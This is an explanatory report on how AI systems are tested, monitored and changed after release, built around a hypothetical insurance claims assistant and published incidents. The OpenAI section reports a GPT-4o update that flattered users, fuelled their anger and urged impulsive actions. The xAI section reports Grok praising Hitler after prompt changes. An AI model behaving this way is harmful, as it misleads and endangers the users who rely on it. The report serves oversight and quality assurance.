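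Unpredictable outputs are an even weaker reason for not testing the harness. The software either blocks a 600-euro payment or it doesn't, and developers can test this without a live model. *Automated structural testing of LLM-based agents* (2026) describes how to do so by scripting the model's replies, recording each step and checking the result automatically. Its evidence is a set of case studies, with no measured comparison against teams that work differently. But Kimi Code, a large and widely used agent, already has high test coverage. A small team may reasonably decide that it can't afford these tests, but that decision is about cost rather than unpredictable outputs.

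Formal tests can also be too lenient. *How to Dogfood Your AI Chat Agent* (2026) describes a chat agent tested on a fixed bank of questions with nine pass marks, including 80% for completed tasks and 95% for safety. The agent normally completes about 92% to 95% of the tasks, and its developers set the completion mark lower to allow for ordinary variation. An update that cut the rate from 93% to 81% would therefore still pass on that measure, although the agent would fail almost three times as often.

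None of these studies compared the products of teams that test informally with those of teams that test formally, so they can't show how many faults each approach misses. Practitioners seem dissatisfied with their testing. One of van der Maden and colleagues' interviewees called the team's methods "not at all scientific", and most interviewees wanted more formal testing than they had achieved. Vibe checks are probably a good way to discover what to measure, but a poor basis for deciding whether a new version is ready for release.

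### From open source to commercial products

The 157 projects include coding agents from OpenAI and Google, so some of this evidence describes commercial developers. But Dai and colleagues warn that closed products may differ, and that public code may omit controls used in hosted services. A company may also keep its attack tests private to avoid helping attackers. The 5% could therefore be well below the share of commercial agents that undergo such tests.

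The samples may also make testing look better than it is elsewhere. Both studies chose projects with many followers on GitHub, and Xiong and colleagues also required a working set of automated tests. Coding agents make up a large part of both samples, and their makers are used to automated testing. A firm that builds a claims assistant may be less used to it, and outsiders can't inspect its code to find out.

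The exact percentages therefore don't apply to commercial products, but commercial products probably have the same type of gap. Any agent that uses tools needs code to read the model's output, check it and act on it, and developers have to simulate the same awkward situations to test that code. The interviews also point to gaps in commercial testing. Seven of the 20 teams in Pan and colleagues' study, including one automating insurance claims, relied on expert review because their test sets were incomplete.

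## How closely are AI systems watched after release?

Teams without a fixed test set, like most of those Pan and colleagues interviewed, often rely on noticing problems after release. Teams mostly watch the data going into a model and the answers coming out, because they can measure both right away. Fewer find out whether the answers were right. Survey figures such as Gradient Flow's 48% do not show how much companies monitor their systems.

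### What a company can measure

The insurer could watch its claims assistant at four points:

| Measurement | Example | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Share of messages about storm damage | A change may be harmless |
| Outputs | Share of claims approved | The share can hold steady while the assistant approves the wrong claims |
| User behaviour | Customers who ask for a human handler | People ask for many reasons |
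| True outcomes | Whether a refused claim deserved payment | The answer may come late or never |

*Monitoring and Observability of Machine Learning Systems* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2025) reports on seven focus groups with 37 practitioners from six organisations in banking, financial technology, industrial technology and online retail. Teams in six of the groups tracked their models' predictions, teams in five tracked the data reaching the model, and teams in four tracked outcomes such as sales or prevented losses. The researchers rated only one group's monitoring as advanced. They rated four groups as "early", which meant that teams did basic tracking, mostly by hand, and rarely acted on it.

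Simple checks caught some faults. One team expected about 5% of its predictions to be positive and would treat a jump to 20% as a clear sign of trouble. Another noticed a fall in the number of predictions and traced it to an input that was arriving empty. But one team took a few months to notice that a filter was excluding a quarter of its data.

### When the inputs change and when the right answer changes

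*From Tea Leaves to System Maps* (Leest, Raibulet and colleagues, 2025) uses "feature drift" for a change in the mix of inputs, as after a storm. This is a change in P(X), the probability of each input X. The paper uses "concept drift" for a change in the right answers, as when the insurer changes its rule on slow leaks. This is a change in P(Y | X), the probability of each correct answer Y given input X.

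A common measure of feature drift is the population stability index. An analyst sorts the inputs into bins, such as types of claim, and compares each bin's actual share now with its expected share, usually taken from the training data or an earlier period:

PSI = sum over all bins of (actual − expected) × ln(actual / expected)

A bin adds nothing to the sum if its share has not moved, and a positive amount if it has moved in either direction. Suppose that at launch 50% of claims were for storm damage, 30% for slow leaks and 20% for theft, and that the shares are now 40%, 30% and 30%:

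(0.4 − 0.5) × ln(0.4/0.5) + 0 + (0.3 − 0.2) × ln(0.3/0.2) ≈ 0.022 + 0.041 ≈ 0.06

Under a common rule of thumb, a value below 0.1 is stable and one above 0.25 should be investigated. The insurer would therefore get no alarm, even though the share of theft claims has risen by half.

The index can also stay at zero while accuracy falls sharply. Suppose the shares stay at 50%, 30% and 20%, but the insurer stops covering slow leaks and nobody updates the assistant's documents. The assistant used to be right about 95% of claims of each type, and the old policy covered every slow leak. It still tells 95% of customers with slow leaks that they are covered, so it is now right about only 5% of them. Because slow leaks are 30% of claims, its overall accuracy falls from 95% to 68%. The share of claims it approves does not change, so monitoring its outputs would not reveal the problem either.

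The index can be high even when accuracy hasn't fallen. If a storm changes the shares to 80%, 12% and 8%, the index rises to about 0.42, but accuracy stays at 95% if the assistant is equally accurate on every type of claim.

The result also depends on the bins. If the analyst had put storm damage and theft in one bin, the index in the worked example would have shown no change, because the two together made up 70% of claims both times. With a small sample, the index can rise even when nothing has changed. With ten equal bins and only 100 new claims, chance alone would produce an index close to 0.1 on average.

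### Outcomes that arrive late or never

A company can detect concept drift directly only if it knows the right answers. A lender may wait months or years to learn whether a borrower defaults. An insurer may learn that it wrongly refused a claim only if the customer appeals or someone rereads the file.

In *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (2026), Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues reviewed 94 academic papers, vendor websites and other sources, and found only two that covered monitoring for concept drift. The gap is smaller than the count of two implies, because many more sources covered monitoring accuracy, which would reveal the same problem once the true outcomes were known. But teams often have to monitor systems without knowing those outcomes. Nearly half the studies in *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (2025), an earlier review by much of the same team, described monitoring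 that did not depend on true outcomes.

Acting on a prediction can also remove the evidence of whether it was right. Suppose a hospital's model predicts that a patient will soon be readmitted, and visits from a nurse prevent the readmission. The records then contain a prediction that did not come true, even though the model may have been right. If the hospital retrains the model on these records, the model may learn that such patients are at low risk.

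Refusing a claim can also prevent the insurer from learning whether the decision was right. Suppose it adds a model that flags 500 of 10,000 monthly claims as fraudulent, and refuses them all. It may later discover fraud among the 9,500 claims it paid, but it won't learn how many of the 500 were honest. To estimate that number, it could have investigators fully examine a random 25 of the flagged claims instead of refusing them automatically. If ten proved honest, the best estimate would be that 40% of flagged claims are honest, though the true share could be anywhere from about 21% to 61%.

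Teams in two of the focus groups kept a comparison group of this kind. One practitioner told Leest and colleagues that the system makes predictions for some traffic "but we don't act on them". Two other teams recognised the problem but could not withhold action, because of regulation or business risk. One of these teams asked affected customers whether the intervention had been appropriate, which gives some evidence, but only about cases where the company acted.

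Even after a team learns the outcomes, it may struggle to connect them to the model. Sales, for example, also change with the season, advertising and competitors' prices, and a new model may have only a small effect.

### Sampling, model judges and complaints

A claims assistant produces text, so the insurer can't find its error rate by counting approvals. The insurer can have people read a sample of conversations, have another language model score them, or wait for complaints.

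If 0.5% of conversations contain a serious error, staff who read 100 at random have about a 60% chance of seeing none. They would find more errors by concentrating on risky cases, such as claims under old contracts, but they could not then use that sample's error rate as an estimate for all conversations.

A model judge can score every conversation, but its errors distort the result. Suppose the assistant gives a wrong answer in 2% of 10,000 conversations, and the judge catches 80% of wrong answers but also flags 5% of right ones. It will flag 160 wrong answers and 490 right ones, so the apparent error rate is 6.5%, and only about a quarter of the flagged conversations contain a real error. If the true rate doubled to 4%, the apparent rate would rise only to 8%, an increase that staff could easily mistake for ordinary variation.

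If the insurer knows how often the judge makes each kind of mistake, it can correct the figure:

true error rate = (share flagged − false alarm rate) / (catch rate − false alarm rate)

Here that gives (0.065 − 0.05) / (0.80 − 0.05) = 0.02, the true rate. To estimate the judge's error rates, people have to check a sample of its verdicts, including some for conversations it passed. They also have to repeat the check, because a judge that does well on burst pipes may do badly on flood exclusions. A judge that uses the same outdated policy as the assistant would pass every wrong answer about slow leaks.

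How to divide work between people and model judges remains unsettled. Rao and colleagues report that participants in NIST workshops asked how human labelling should interact with model judges. They also cite earlier warnings that people may be unable to keep up with live monitoring at scale.

The number of complaints depends on how many answers are wrong, how many customers notice and how easily they can object. Suppose an assistant gives 200 wrong answers a month, and a new feedback button raises the share of affected customers who complain from 2% to 6%. Complaints rise from 4 to 12 a month, although the assistant has not got worse. Some customers will also complain about correct refusals.

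Many companies have no organised way to collect such reports. One team in the focus groups wanted customer feedback, but its product had no place for customers to enter it. In five of the seven sessions, teams relied on informal judgements by analysts, product staff or other colleagues. "Our colleagues are our monitoring tool," one practitioner said. Colleagues may recognise an odd result that no automatic check covers, but they can report only what they happen to see.

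Reading conversations also raises privacy problems. Participants in the NIST workshops asked how to review logs while protecting privacy. According to work cited by Rao and colleagues, logs may contain personal data that a company cannot legally share without consent, and promises to business customers may also prevent sharing. The builder of the claims assistant may therefore have to rely on the insurer to read the conversations and report what went wrong.

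### Alert fatigue

More measurements don't necessarily mean closer monitoring, because each one can raise false alarms. If the insurer tested 200 columns of data for drift every day, and each test had a 5% chance of a false alarm, staff would receive about ten false alarms a day. People who keep investigating alerts and finding nothing tend to stop taking them seriously, a problem known as alert fatigue. Fifteen of the sources that Naveed and colleagues reviewed reported trouble with alert quality or with setting alarm levels.

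Statistical tests also become more sensitive as the amount of data grows. With a million messages, a rise in the share of theft claims from 20% to 20.2% would be five times the standard error, the typical size of a chance variation. A test would flag the rise, though it would hardly matter to the insurer. The stability index would stay close to zero because it measures how large a shift is, not how confidently it can be detected.

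Staff can't tell from a drift alert alone how to respond, even when the shift is large and real. In their review, Leest and colleagues give the example of a shopping site where visits from younger users suddenly drop. If the cause is an advertising campaign aimed at older shoppers, the team can wait. If a competitor's sale has changed how younger users behave, the team needs to retrain the model. If the data is faulty, the team needs to repair it. The drift alert looks the same in all three cases. Practitioners in the focus groups had this difficulty too. One said the "tricky thing" about metrics was that "they naturally go up or down".

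That practitioner's team reduced false alarms by combining signals. For example, it reacted when missing values and predictions changed together. This works well for faults that affect several measurements, but it could delay finding a fault that appears in only one.

Automatic retraining can make matters worse when nobody knows why the data changed. The same team had retrained a model on data from a temporary event, and the model's performance fell when the pattern disappeared. The team also spent "a pretty busy two weeks" tracing a rise in its model's false alarms to a change in how it imported data. The company had recorded its configuration changes, but nobody had linked those records to the alerts.

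Similarly, Rao and colleagues' workshop participants said it was often unclear what to monitor and what the plan was once someone detected an anomaly. For an alert to be useful, the insurer would need to decide which person receives it and when to switch the assistant off.

### What open-source projects track and log

Zampetti, Stocchetti and colleagues (2026), in *How are MLOps Frameworks Used in Open Source Projects?*, searched code on GitHub for eight tools for managing machine learning. They started with 53,925 listed projects and removed tutorials, projects with fewer than ten stars and those not written mainly in Python. They then found the tools in use in 969 projects.

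Most of these projects used experiment trackers, which record the settings and results of each training run. Weights & Biases appeared in 447 projects and MLflow in 400. Evidently AI, which checks data and models for drift and other faults, appeared in 23, and Deepchecks, a similar tool, in five. Allowing for projects that used more than one tool, about 87% had an experiment tracker and fewer than 3% had one of the two drift tools. None of the five Deepchecks projects used its live monitoring feature. A "monitoring" feature in Weights & Biases was used in 406 projects, but mainly to follow training runs rather than live systems.

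Developers can add an experiment tracker with a few lines of code, and it is useful from the first day of training. Drift monitoring is useful only once a model is live, and many open-source projects may never run a live service. Companies can also buy monitoring services or write their own checks. The figure of less than 3% therefore doesn't estimate how many companies monitor drift. Before the filtering, Evidently AI had 3,936 listed projects, compared with 5,692 for Weights & Biases. Only 33 Evidently AI projects remained afterward, compared with 688 for Weights & Biases, so much of the interest in this drift tool seems to come from tutorials and small projects.

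Logs would let someone check later how a system had behaved. Foalem, Da Silva and colleagues (2025), in *Logging Requirement for Continuous Auditing of Responsible Machine Learning-based Applications*, studied 85 GitHub projects that used software libraries for fairness, privacy, explainability or security. These developers should have been more likely than most to record such matters. The researchers examined a sample of 340 logging statements, the lines of code that write information to a log:

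| Information logged | Statements |
|---|---|
| No metric, mostly general or debugging messages | 249 (73.2%) |
| Training settings | 48 (14.1%) |
| Model performance | 17 (5.0%) |
| Model weights | 15 (4.4%) |
| Unclear | 11 (3.2%) |

None of the statements the researchers could classify recorded a fairness or privacy measure, although 14 of the projects used fairness tools and 26 used privacy tools. Some developers may have calculated these measures and saved the results elsewhere, such as in a report or spreadsheet. Many of the statements also concern training, so the study offers only indirect evidence about live monitoring. If a live system has the same gap, an auditor checking whether its decisions became less fair over a year may have no record to examine.

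Foalem and colleagues also wrote to 2,735 contributors, but only 22 replied, too few to show how common any practice is. One said that logging did not support responsible AI "because the top-down commitment is missing".

### Few trials of monitoring in live use

Buyers of monitoring tools have little independent evidence that the tools work. Of the 78 sources in Naveed and colleagues' review that presented a monitoring method or tool, 45 gave no formal evaluation, 24 reported tests on stored data or in controlled settings, and nine reported evaluations in live production. Tests on stored data can show whether a monitor detects known faults, but not whether staff notice its alerts and fix the problems.

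The evidence is weakest for generative AI, where much of it consists of vendors' claims. One vendor, Superwise, says it has monitored more than 10 billion model outputs. That indicates heavy use, but a buyer would also need to know how many faults the tool caught and missed, and how many of its alerts were false.

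## What happens when a model, a prompt or a setting changes?

Many of the faults that monitoring has to catch begin with a deliberate change. A company can test a change first, try it on a few users and keep the old version ready, but it doesn't always do so. In open-source projects, developers usually don't mention a prompt change in the note that accompanies it. OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic have each described changes that got past their tests or reviews and made a live product worse.

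### Who can see a change

| What changes | Example in the claims assistant | Who knows about it |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The developer replaces it with a newer one | The developer, and the builder if the developer announces it |
| System prompt | The builder adds an instruction to keep letters short | The builder |
| Settings | The model does less reasoning before it answers | Whoever chose the setting |
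| Retrieved data | The insurer rewrites its rule on slow leaks | The insurer |
| Tools | The payment system starts to reject amounts with a comma | The owner of the payment system |
| Serving software, which runs the model and delivers its answers | Requests go to a different group of servers | The developer or its cloud supplier |

Nobody in the chain automatically sees all six, and customers see only the answers. Developers also write system prompts for their own chatbots, and most kept them private in 2025. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025), OpenAI and Google disclosed none for their leading systems. Meta and DeepSeek let anyone download their models but did not disclose the system prompts for their own hosted services. xAI published the prompts for its chatbot Grok. At least one published prompt left out the descriptions of the model's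 tools.

### Releasing a change in steps

Suppose the builder wants to move the claims assistant to a newer model. It starts by fixing versions, so that it knows what it is comparing. Developers often offer a model under a general name, which points to the newest version, and a dated name, which keeps pointing to the same one. The builder should use the dated name and record the versions of the prompt, harness, settings and insurance documents. The developer can still change the serving software, so this doesn't keep everything fixed. Developers also retire old models, so the builder will eventually have to switch anyway.

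The builder then runs its regression tests on both versions. Because outputs vary, it can't require every case to pass. If the suite has 200 cases and each passes 98% of the time, the chance that all of them pass is 0.98²⁰⁰, or about 2%, even when nothing has changed. It is more workable to run every case several times on each version and block the update if the pass rate falls by more than an agreed margin. A few results, such as a payment before the identity check, should block the update even if they happen only once.

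The test suite should also grow. In a workflow that Lee and Kahng designed, a user who finds a failure writes down why the answer was wrong, and the system suggests similar cases for the user to label. All of these cases stay in the test set, so users are more likely to notice if a later prompt edit undoes the fix.

Next, the builder can run the new version alongside the old one on the same live claims, while customers get only the old version's answers. If the versions disagree on 60 of 2,000 claims, staff can read just those 60, although they will miss any mistake that both versions make. The builder has to disconnect the new version from the payment system, or it will pay some customers twice. The method also works poorly for long conversations, because the customer's second message responds to the old version's first answer.

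If the results look good, the builder gives the new version to a small share of customers, which engineers call a canary release. At 10,000 claims a month, a 5% share is about 17 claims a day. A serious error that affects 1% of claims would turn up about once every six days, so a two-day trial would probably miss it. The builder should assign versions by customer rather than by message, so that no conversation switches versions halfway through.

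Rolling back to the old version is quick only if the builder has kept every part of it, since a prompt rewritten for the new model may work badly with the old one. The builder should decide beforehand which results would trigger a rollback and who can order it. A rollback can't recover money the assistant has already paid out or undo decisions customers made because of wrong advice.

A spelling correction doesn't need all these steps, so the builder can agree in advance which steps each kind of change needs. Makers of medical devices can similarly have plans for future changes approved beforehand, and the EU's rule on substantial modifications encourages this kind of planning.

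### How often developers explain a prompt change

Tafreshipour, Almeida and colleagues (2024), in *Prompting in the Wild*, traced 1,262 prompt changes in 243 projects on GitHub up to August 2024. All the projects used the programming language Python and had at least 50 stars, ten contributors and six months of active development. When developers save a change, they write a short note called a commit message. The researchers examined 931 of these messages:

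| What the developer wrote | Messages | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the prompt change | 727 | 78.1% |
| A general remark, such as "Tweak prompts" | 142 | 15.3% |
| Specific details of the change or its purpose | 62 | 6.7% |

According to the paper's summary, developers documented 21.9% of prompt changes, but the figure is a share of commit messages, and one message can accompany several changes. It may also understate how much developers wrote down. A developer who adds a feature may describe the feature but not its prompt, or may explain the prompt in a discussion thread. Tafreshipour and colleagues classed about 60% of the commits as feature work, though earlier studies found that such automatic sorting is right only about half the time.

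In 101 projects with documented prompt changes, the researchers found only seven with test cases or example inputs that let them compare the model's answers before and after. The answers changed as the developer had intended in four projects, stayed the same in two, and changed in an unintended way in one. Seven projects are far too few to estimate how often prompt changes fail. Some of the other 94 projects may also have had tests, since some prompts depended on databases or outside services that the researchers couldn't recreate.

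Prompts also tend to grow. Developers added components, such as instructions or examples, more than three times as often as they removed them, and a long prompt can contradict itself. In one project, the original instruction was to write code in chunks of 400 lines. A developer changed the number to 150 but left in a final line that asked for the next 400. The researchers confirmed 15 contradictions of this kind, but there may have been more, because they checked by hand only the 205 changes that a language model had flagged as suspicious.

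Teams edit prompts so often partly because it takes little time or effort. One practitioner told Lee and Kahng, "if we could fix it with prompting, we did." Another put new safeguards in the system prompt so that the team could respond quickly to attacks. This speed helps in an emergency, but it also makes it easy to skip the tests.

### Why some teams keep old models

Switching to a better model can make a product worse. Pan and colleagues found that some teams keep an old model running alongside its replacement because their prompts, harness and tests are fitted to the old model's behaviour, and an upgrade would break the agent. They cite only one of their 20 interviewed teams for this, so it is unclear how common the practice is. In their survey, 59% of deployed agents used more than one model, but teams also had other reasons for doing so, such as sending easy tasks to a cheaper model.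 Seventeen of the 20 interviewed teams used closed models, which the supplier can withdraw.

It can be hard to tell whether an update has made a model worse or only different. In 2023, Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou compared the March and June versions of GPT-4 and reported that its accuracy at recognising prime numbers had fallen from 97.6% to 2.4%. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor objected that every number in the test was prime. By their account, the March version almost always answered "prime" and the June version almost always answered "not prime", so the test had detected a change in the model's usual answer rather than a loss of ability. Chen, Zaharia and Zou later added numbers that were not prime and still found that accuracy fell, from 84% to 51%.

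They also reported that the share of GPT-4's answers to programming questions that would run directly as code had fallen from 52% to 10%. Much of this fall came from the newer version putting formatting marks around its code, so the code was not necessarily worse. But a product that ran the answers without removing the marks would have stopped working, so a change in formatting can matter as much to a builder as a loss of ability.

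### OpenAI's sycophantic update

Outsiders can reconstruct a failed change in detail only if the company publishes an account of it. Companies tend to do this after users have noticed the problem, and they choose what to include. Outsiders therefore can't tell from the published cases how often changes go wrong, or whether companies that publish nothing have had more or fewer failures than those that publish accounts.

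On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model it used in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that, before the release, the company ran fixed test sets on areas such as mathematics, coding and personality, as well as safety tests that mostly concerned malicious users. Experts also tried the model by hand, and a small number of users received it in an A/B test.

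Results on the test sets generally looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the model, but some of the experts said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. No release test measured sycophancy, although staff had been discussing the risk for a while. OpenAI weighed the experts' concerns against the good results and released the update.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial. One used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra reward in training, and users sometimes prefer agreeable answers. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Testing each change separately could not have revealed their combined effect.

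A slower release might not have helped either. The A/B test was already a limited release, but it measured whether people liked the answers, and flattery can make people like them more.

By Sunday, 27 April, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt to reduce the harm, and on Monday it began restoring the old version, a process that took about 24 hours. It promised to add tests for sycophancy, to let behaviour problems block a release even when the metrics look good, and to announce even subtle updates. It had not announced this one in advance because it expected the effect to be small. OpenAI admits it made a bad decision, but it gives no test scores and does not say how many experts had doubts, so outsiders can't judge how strong the warning was.

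### Two changes to Grok's instructions

xAI's failures concerned who could change a prompt and which code could add to it. On 14 May 2025, somebody edited the instructions of the Grok bot that replies to posts on the social network X. The bot then brought up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in answers to unrelated questions. In a statement reproduced by VentureBeat, xAI said the edit was unauthorised and had circumvented its review process for prompt changes. It promised to publish Grok's prompts, to prevent employees from changing them without review, and to have a team monitor Grok's answers around the clock. It did not name the person or explain how the edit got through.

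Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* (2025) reports an earlier incident in February, when Grok briefly censored sources critical of Elon Musk and Donald Trump and an xAI co-founder blamed an employee's unapproved prompt change. A review process gives little protection if one employee can skip it. Software can enforce review by refusing any prompt change that a second person has not approved.

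By xAI's account, the next failure began late on 7 July, when an update to other code unintentionally added a set of old instructions to the bot's prompt. One told Grok that it was not afraid to offend "people who are politically correct", and another told it to reflect the tone of the post it was answering. Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". According to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), xAI found the responsible lines through experiments, including tests with parts of the instructions removed.

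The update was live for 16 hours. Staff noticed the replies on the morning of 8 July, but the bot kept posting until mid-afternoon. xAI had promised round-the-clock monitoring two months earlier.

xAI's head of legal affairs told members of Congress that the episode was "a bug, plain and simple" in the code connecting Grok to X, and that the model itself was unaffected. Jewish Insider, which obtained the letter, reports that she also said xAI conducts extensive evaluations before any update. If so, the tests either did not run on this change or did not include the kind of posts that Grok imitated. xAI said it had deleted the instructions and added tests before release.

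This explanation may be incomplete. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) reports that xAI had also changed Grok's public instructions over the weekend of 4 July, telling it not to shy away from "politically incorrect" claims. The following weekend Musk, who owns xAI, wrote that his team had tried to solve "this" with the system prompt but that too much "garbage" was coming in at the model level, in a post quoted in *Bacon joins probe into Musk and Grok AI over allegations of antisemitism* (Wendling, 2025). Musk may have meant Grok's behaviour in general, but his remark is hard to reconcile with a fault only in the surrounding code.

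A year later, xAI's policy on severe risks still gave the company much discretion over when to retest its models. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026) commits the company to a full assessment of its leading models at least once a year. The company "may" also run smaller evaluations after events such as a model update, a serious incident or a riskier use of the model. A prompt edit would seem to qualify only if xAI judged that it raised the risk. xAI may have stricter unpublished rules for everyday changes.

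### Three faults in Anthropic's servers

In August and September 2025, Anthropic's Claude models sometimes gave worse answers because of faults in the software and servers that ran them. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes what happened:

| Fault | Effect | Began | Main repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong routing | Some requests went to servers set up for much longer texts | 5 August | 4 September |
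| Corrupted output | Thai or Chinese characters could appear in English answers | 25 August | 2 September |
| Faulty choice of tokens | The most likely next token sometimes dropped out of consideration | 25–26 August | 4–12 September, depending on the model |

Anthropic's benchmarks, safety evaluations, spot checks and canary releases did not catch the faults in time. The benchmarks missed them partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake. The routing fault was also rare at first, affecting about 0.8% of requests to one model, Sonnet 4. If it cut accuracy on those requests from 95% to 75%, the model's overall accuracy would fall by only 0.16 percentage points. By the formula for comparing two versions, a tester would need nearly 300,000 cases per version to detect that drop reliably.

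Some users were affected much more than average because once a request had gone to the wrong server, later messages in the same conversation were likely to go there too. On 29 August, a routine change to how requests were distributed among servers sent more of them to the wrong servers, and in the worst hour the fault affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. About 30% of users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had at least one message misrouted. Complaints rose sharply that day, but staff didn't immediately connect them to the change. Privacy controls also limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not reported.

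The token fault went back to December 2024, when engineers added a workaround for a rounding problem. In August they fixed what they believed was the cause and removed the workaround, which had been hiding a different fault. That fault appeared only with certain models and sizes of request group, and it could change when engineers turned on debugging tools, so a regression test might easily have missed it.

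Anthropic said it would make its evaluations more sensitive and run them continuously on live systems. It also added a test for unexpected characters and replaced the faulty method with an exact one, which is slightly less efficient. Fixing the model version would not have protected a builder from these faults, because the version had not changed. To detect them, the builder would have had to run its own tests on a schedule, as well as after the changes it knew about.

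### Claude Code in 2026

Anthropic published a comparable account in April 2026, after about two months of complaints about Claude Code. This time the causes were three changes to the product around the model. On 4 March, the company lowered the default amount of reasoning from high to medium because some users were waiting too long for answers. Its tests had detected only slightly worse results on most tasks, according to The Decoder, but it misjudged how much users would mind. They found the product less intelligent, and Anthropic reversed the change on 7 April.

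The other two changes had effects that the tests missed. On 26 March, Anthropic released a change meant to clear old reasoning once from any session left idle for over an hour. A bug cleared it again at every later turn, which Anthropic said made Claude "seem forgetful and repetitive" (quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, 2026). The remaining change, to the system prompt, lowered quality by about 3%.

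According to InfoQ (2026), a software news site, Anthropic's checks failed because staff were using different builds from the public, the reasoning bug appeared only in sessions that someone had left and resumed, and the test suite was too narrow to detect a 3% drop. Detecting a drop that small can take about a thousand test cases per version.

One user, Stella Laurenzo, checked the decline independently by analysing 6,852 session files, and found that Claude had moved from researching a problem first towards editing code straight away. Anthropic's account describes similar symptoms but does not confirm all of Laurenzo's findings. A customer without detailed logs could not have done this analysis.

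Anthropic promised to have more staff use the public version, to run broader tests for every change to the system prompt, and to release changes gradually, with a waiting period to watch for problems. It had already promised more sensitive evaluations in September 2025, after server faults. The new faults were in the harness, prompt and settings, so they do not prove that Anthropic broke its earlier promise. But its tests missed a decline in quality both times.

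In these cases, the less obvious problems lasted longer. xAI switched Grok off after 16 hours, and OpenAI began its rollback four days after the release started. Anthropic's routing fault lasted 30 days before the main repair, and the lower reasoning setting stayed in place for 34 days.

### How documents fall out of date

A document that was accurate when written can be wrong a month later. If an engineer raises the payment cap in the harness from 500 to 750 euros, the assistant can immediately pay larger claims, but the insurer's risk assessment still gives the old limit. No test fails, because the software doesn't use the risk assessment. If a document makes 20 statements about a system, and each has a 5% chance per month of becoming wrong, about nine will be wrong after a year unless someone updates them.

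xAI promised in May 2025 that the public could review every change to Grok's prompts. But Willison pointed out in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* that the published prompt history lacked the line about political correctness that xAI blamed for the July failure. Someone who relied on the published history would have been wrong about the live bot's instructions.

Willison recommended that xAI publish each new prompt automatically when it goes live, instead of by hand. That would prevent delays, but it might not have revealed the July instructions, because other code had added them to the prompt. To catch them, xAI would have had to record the complete text the model received.

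A system card can similarly become outdated when a developer updates a model without renaming it. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness since May 2024. It describes safety testing in system cards for big launches, and it admitted that its release notes for the April 2025 update lacked enough information. A customer who read the original card that month would have learned little about the version then in use.

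Some companies could avoid part of this work by having software write the records. Nirujan and colleagues describe systems that save the origin of the data, the training settings and the test results in a form that other programs can check. Records created by the release process are more likely to match the version in use. A person still has to write down why the version changed, which developers rarely did in the commit messages that Tafreshipour and colleagues studied.

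## What do developers publish about their tests, and can it be trusted?

The builder of the claims assistant usually has to judge the underlying model from its developer's system card. Leading developers now publish long accounts of their tests, but outsiders can't reproduce some of the most important results. Companies that build agents from these models publish far less.

### What a useful system card contains

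Suppose the builder published a system card for the claims assistant. It could fill in each entry vaguely, or precisely enough for others to check:

| Entry | Vague | Checkable |
|---|---|---|
| Version | "The latest release" | Model, prompt and harness as of 3 March |
| Conditions | "Realistic use" | Settings, available tools, one attempt per claim |
| Sample | "Extensive testing" | 300 closed claims, 20 of them under old contracts |
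| Results | "Highly accurate" | 291 of 300 decisions matched a senior handler's |
| Failures | "Some limitations remain" | Six of the nine errors concerned flood exclusions |
| Release decision | "Approved" | 97% required; a named manager approved it, with handlers deciding all flood claims |

A reader can calculate from the precise entries that the true match rate is probably between about 94% and 99%. An insurer with many old contracts would also learn that it should test flood exclusions itself.

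*Audit Cards* (2025), which draws on 25 earlier works about AI evaluation, proposes that test reports also state who did the testing, what access they had, what protected the process from interference and who reviewed the results. An outside tester with two days and a restricted version of the model may miss faults that an employee would find.

Test scores also depend on the exact settings. EvalEval, a project that collects published test results, asks developers to disclose how much reasoning the model could do, which version of the harness they used and how many attempts they allowed. A model with a 60% chance of solving each task would score about 60% with one attempt per task, but about 97% (1 − 0.4⁴) with four independent attempts if any success counts. Without the number of attempts, readers can't tell which of these a published score measures.

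Incomplete cards are an old problem. *Systematic Analysis of 32,111 AI Model Cards* (2024), by Weixin Liang and colleagues, covers cards on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Developers filled in the section on training most often, and those on environmental impact, limitations and evaluation least often. Anyone can upload a model to the site, so the findings reflect how developers in general fill in cards more than how companies with paying customers do.

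### Thirty AI agents

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) covers 30 commercial agents chosen from 95 candidates. Each agent was available to the public, could carry out general tasks with little supervision, and either attracted wide interest or came from a major company. Seven of the researchers filled in 45 fields about each agent from public documents, websites and demonstrations, and a second person reviewed every entry. The companies then had four weeks to send corrections. The results describe the agents as of the end of 2025.

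The researchers found no published results from internal safety tests for 25 of the 30 agents, and no information about third-party tests for 23. Nine agents had published scores on capability benchmarks, often without any safety results. According to the project's website, AI Agent Index, 13 of the agents had the highest levels of autonomy, and only four of those had published safety tests of the agent itself: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use.

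The researchers counted only information about the agent itself, so Anthropic's tests of Claude did not count for a product built on Claude. This is reasonable, since Gringras found that a harness can change a model's safety scores considerably. But as a result, the 25 agents without results include many that ran on models whose developers had tested and documented them.

The study uses "none found" when the researchers saw no public information and "none" when they confirmed that something did not exist. The figures of 25 and 23 describe missing information rather than confirmed failures to test. Only four of the 30 agents' developers sent substantive comments, so the researchers had little chance to learn about unpublished work.

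Information was scarcest for agents that automate business tasks, the category closest to the claims assistant. About 66% of their safety fields were empty, compared with 44% for chat products. Makers of business software may show customers test reports that the researchers could not see, under confidentiality agreements. HubSpot, for example, disclosed that an outside firm had tested the security of its agents but did not publish the method or the results, which a customer could request.

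### The Transparency Index

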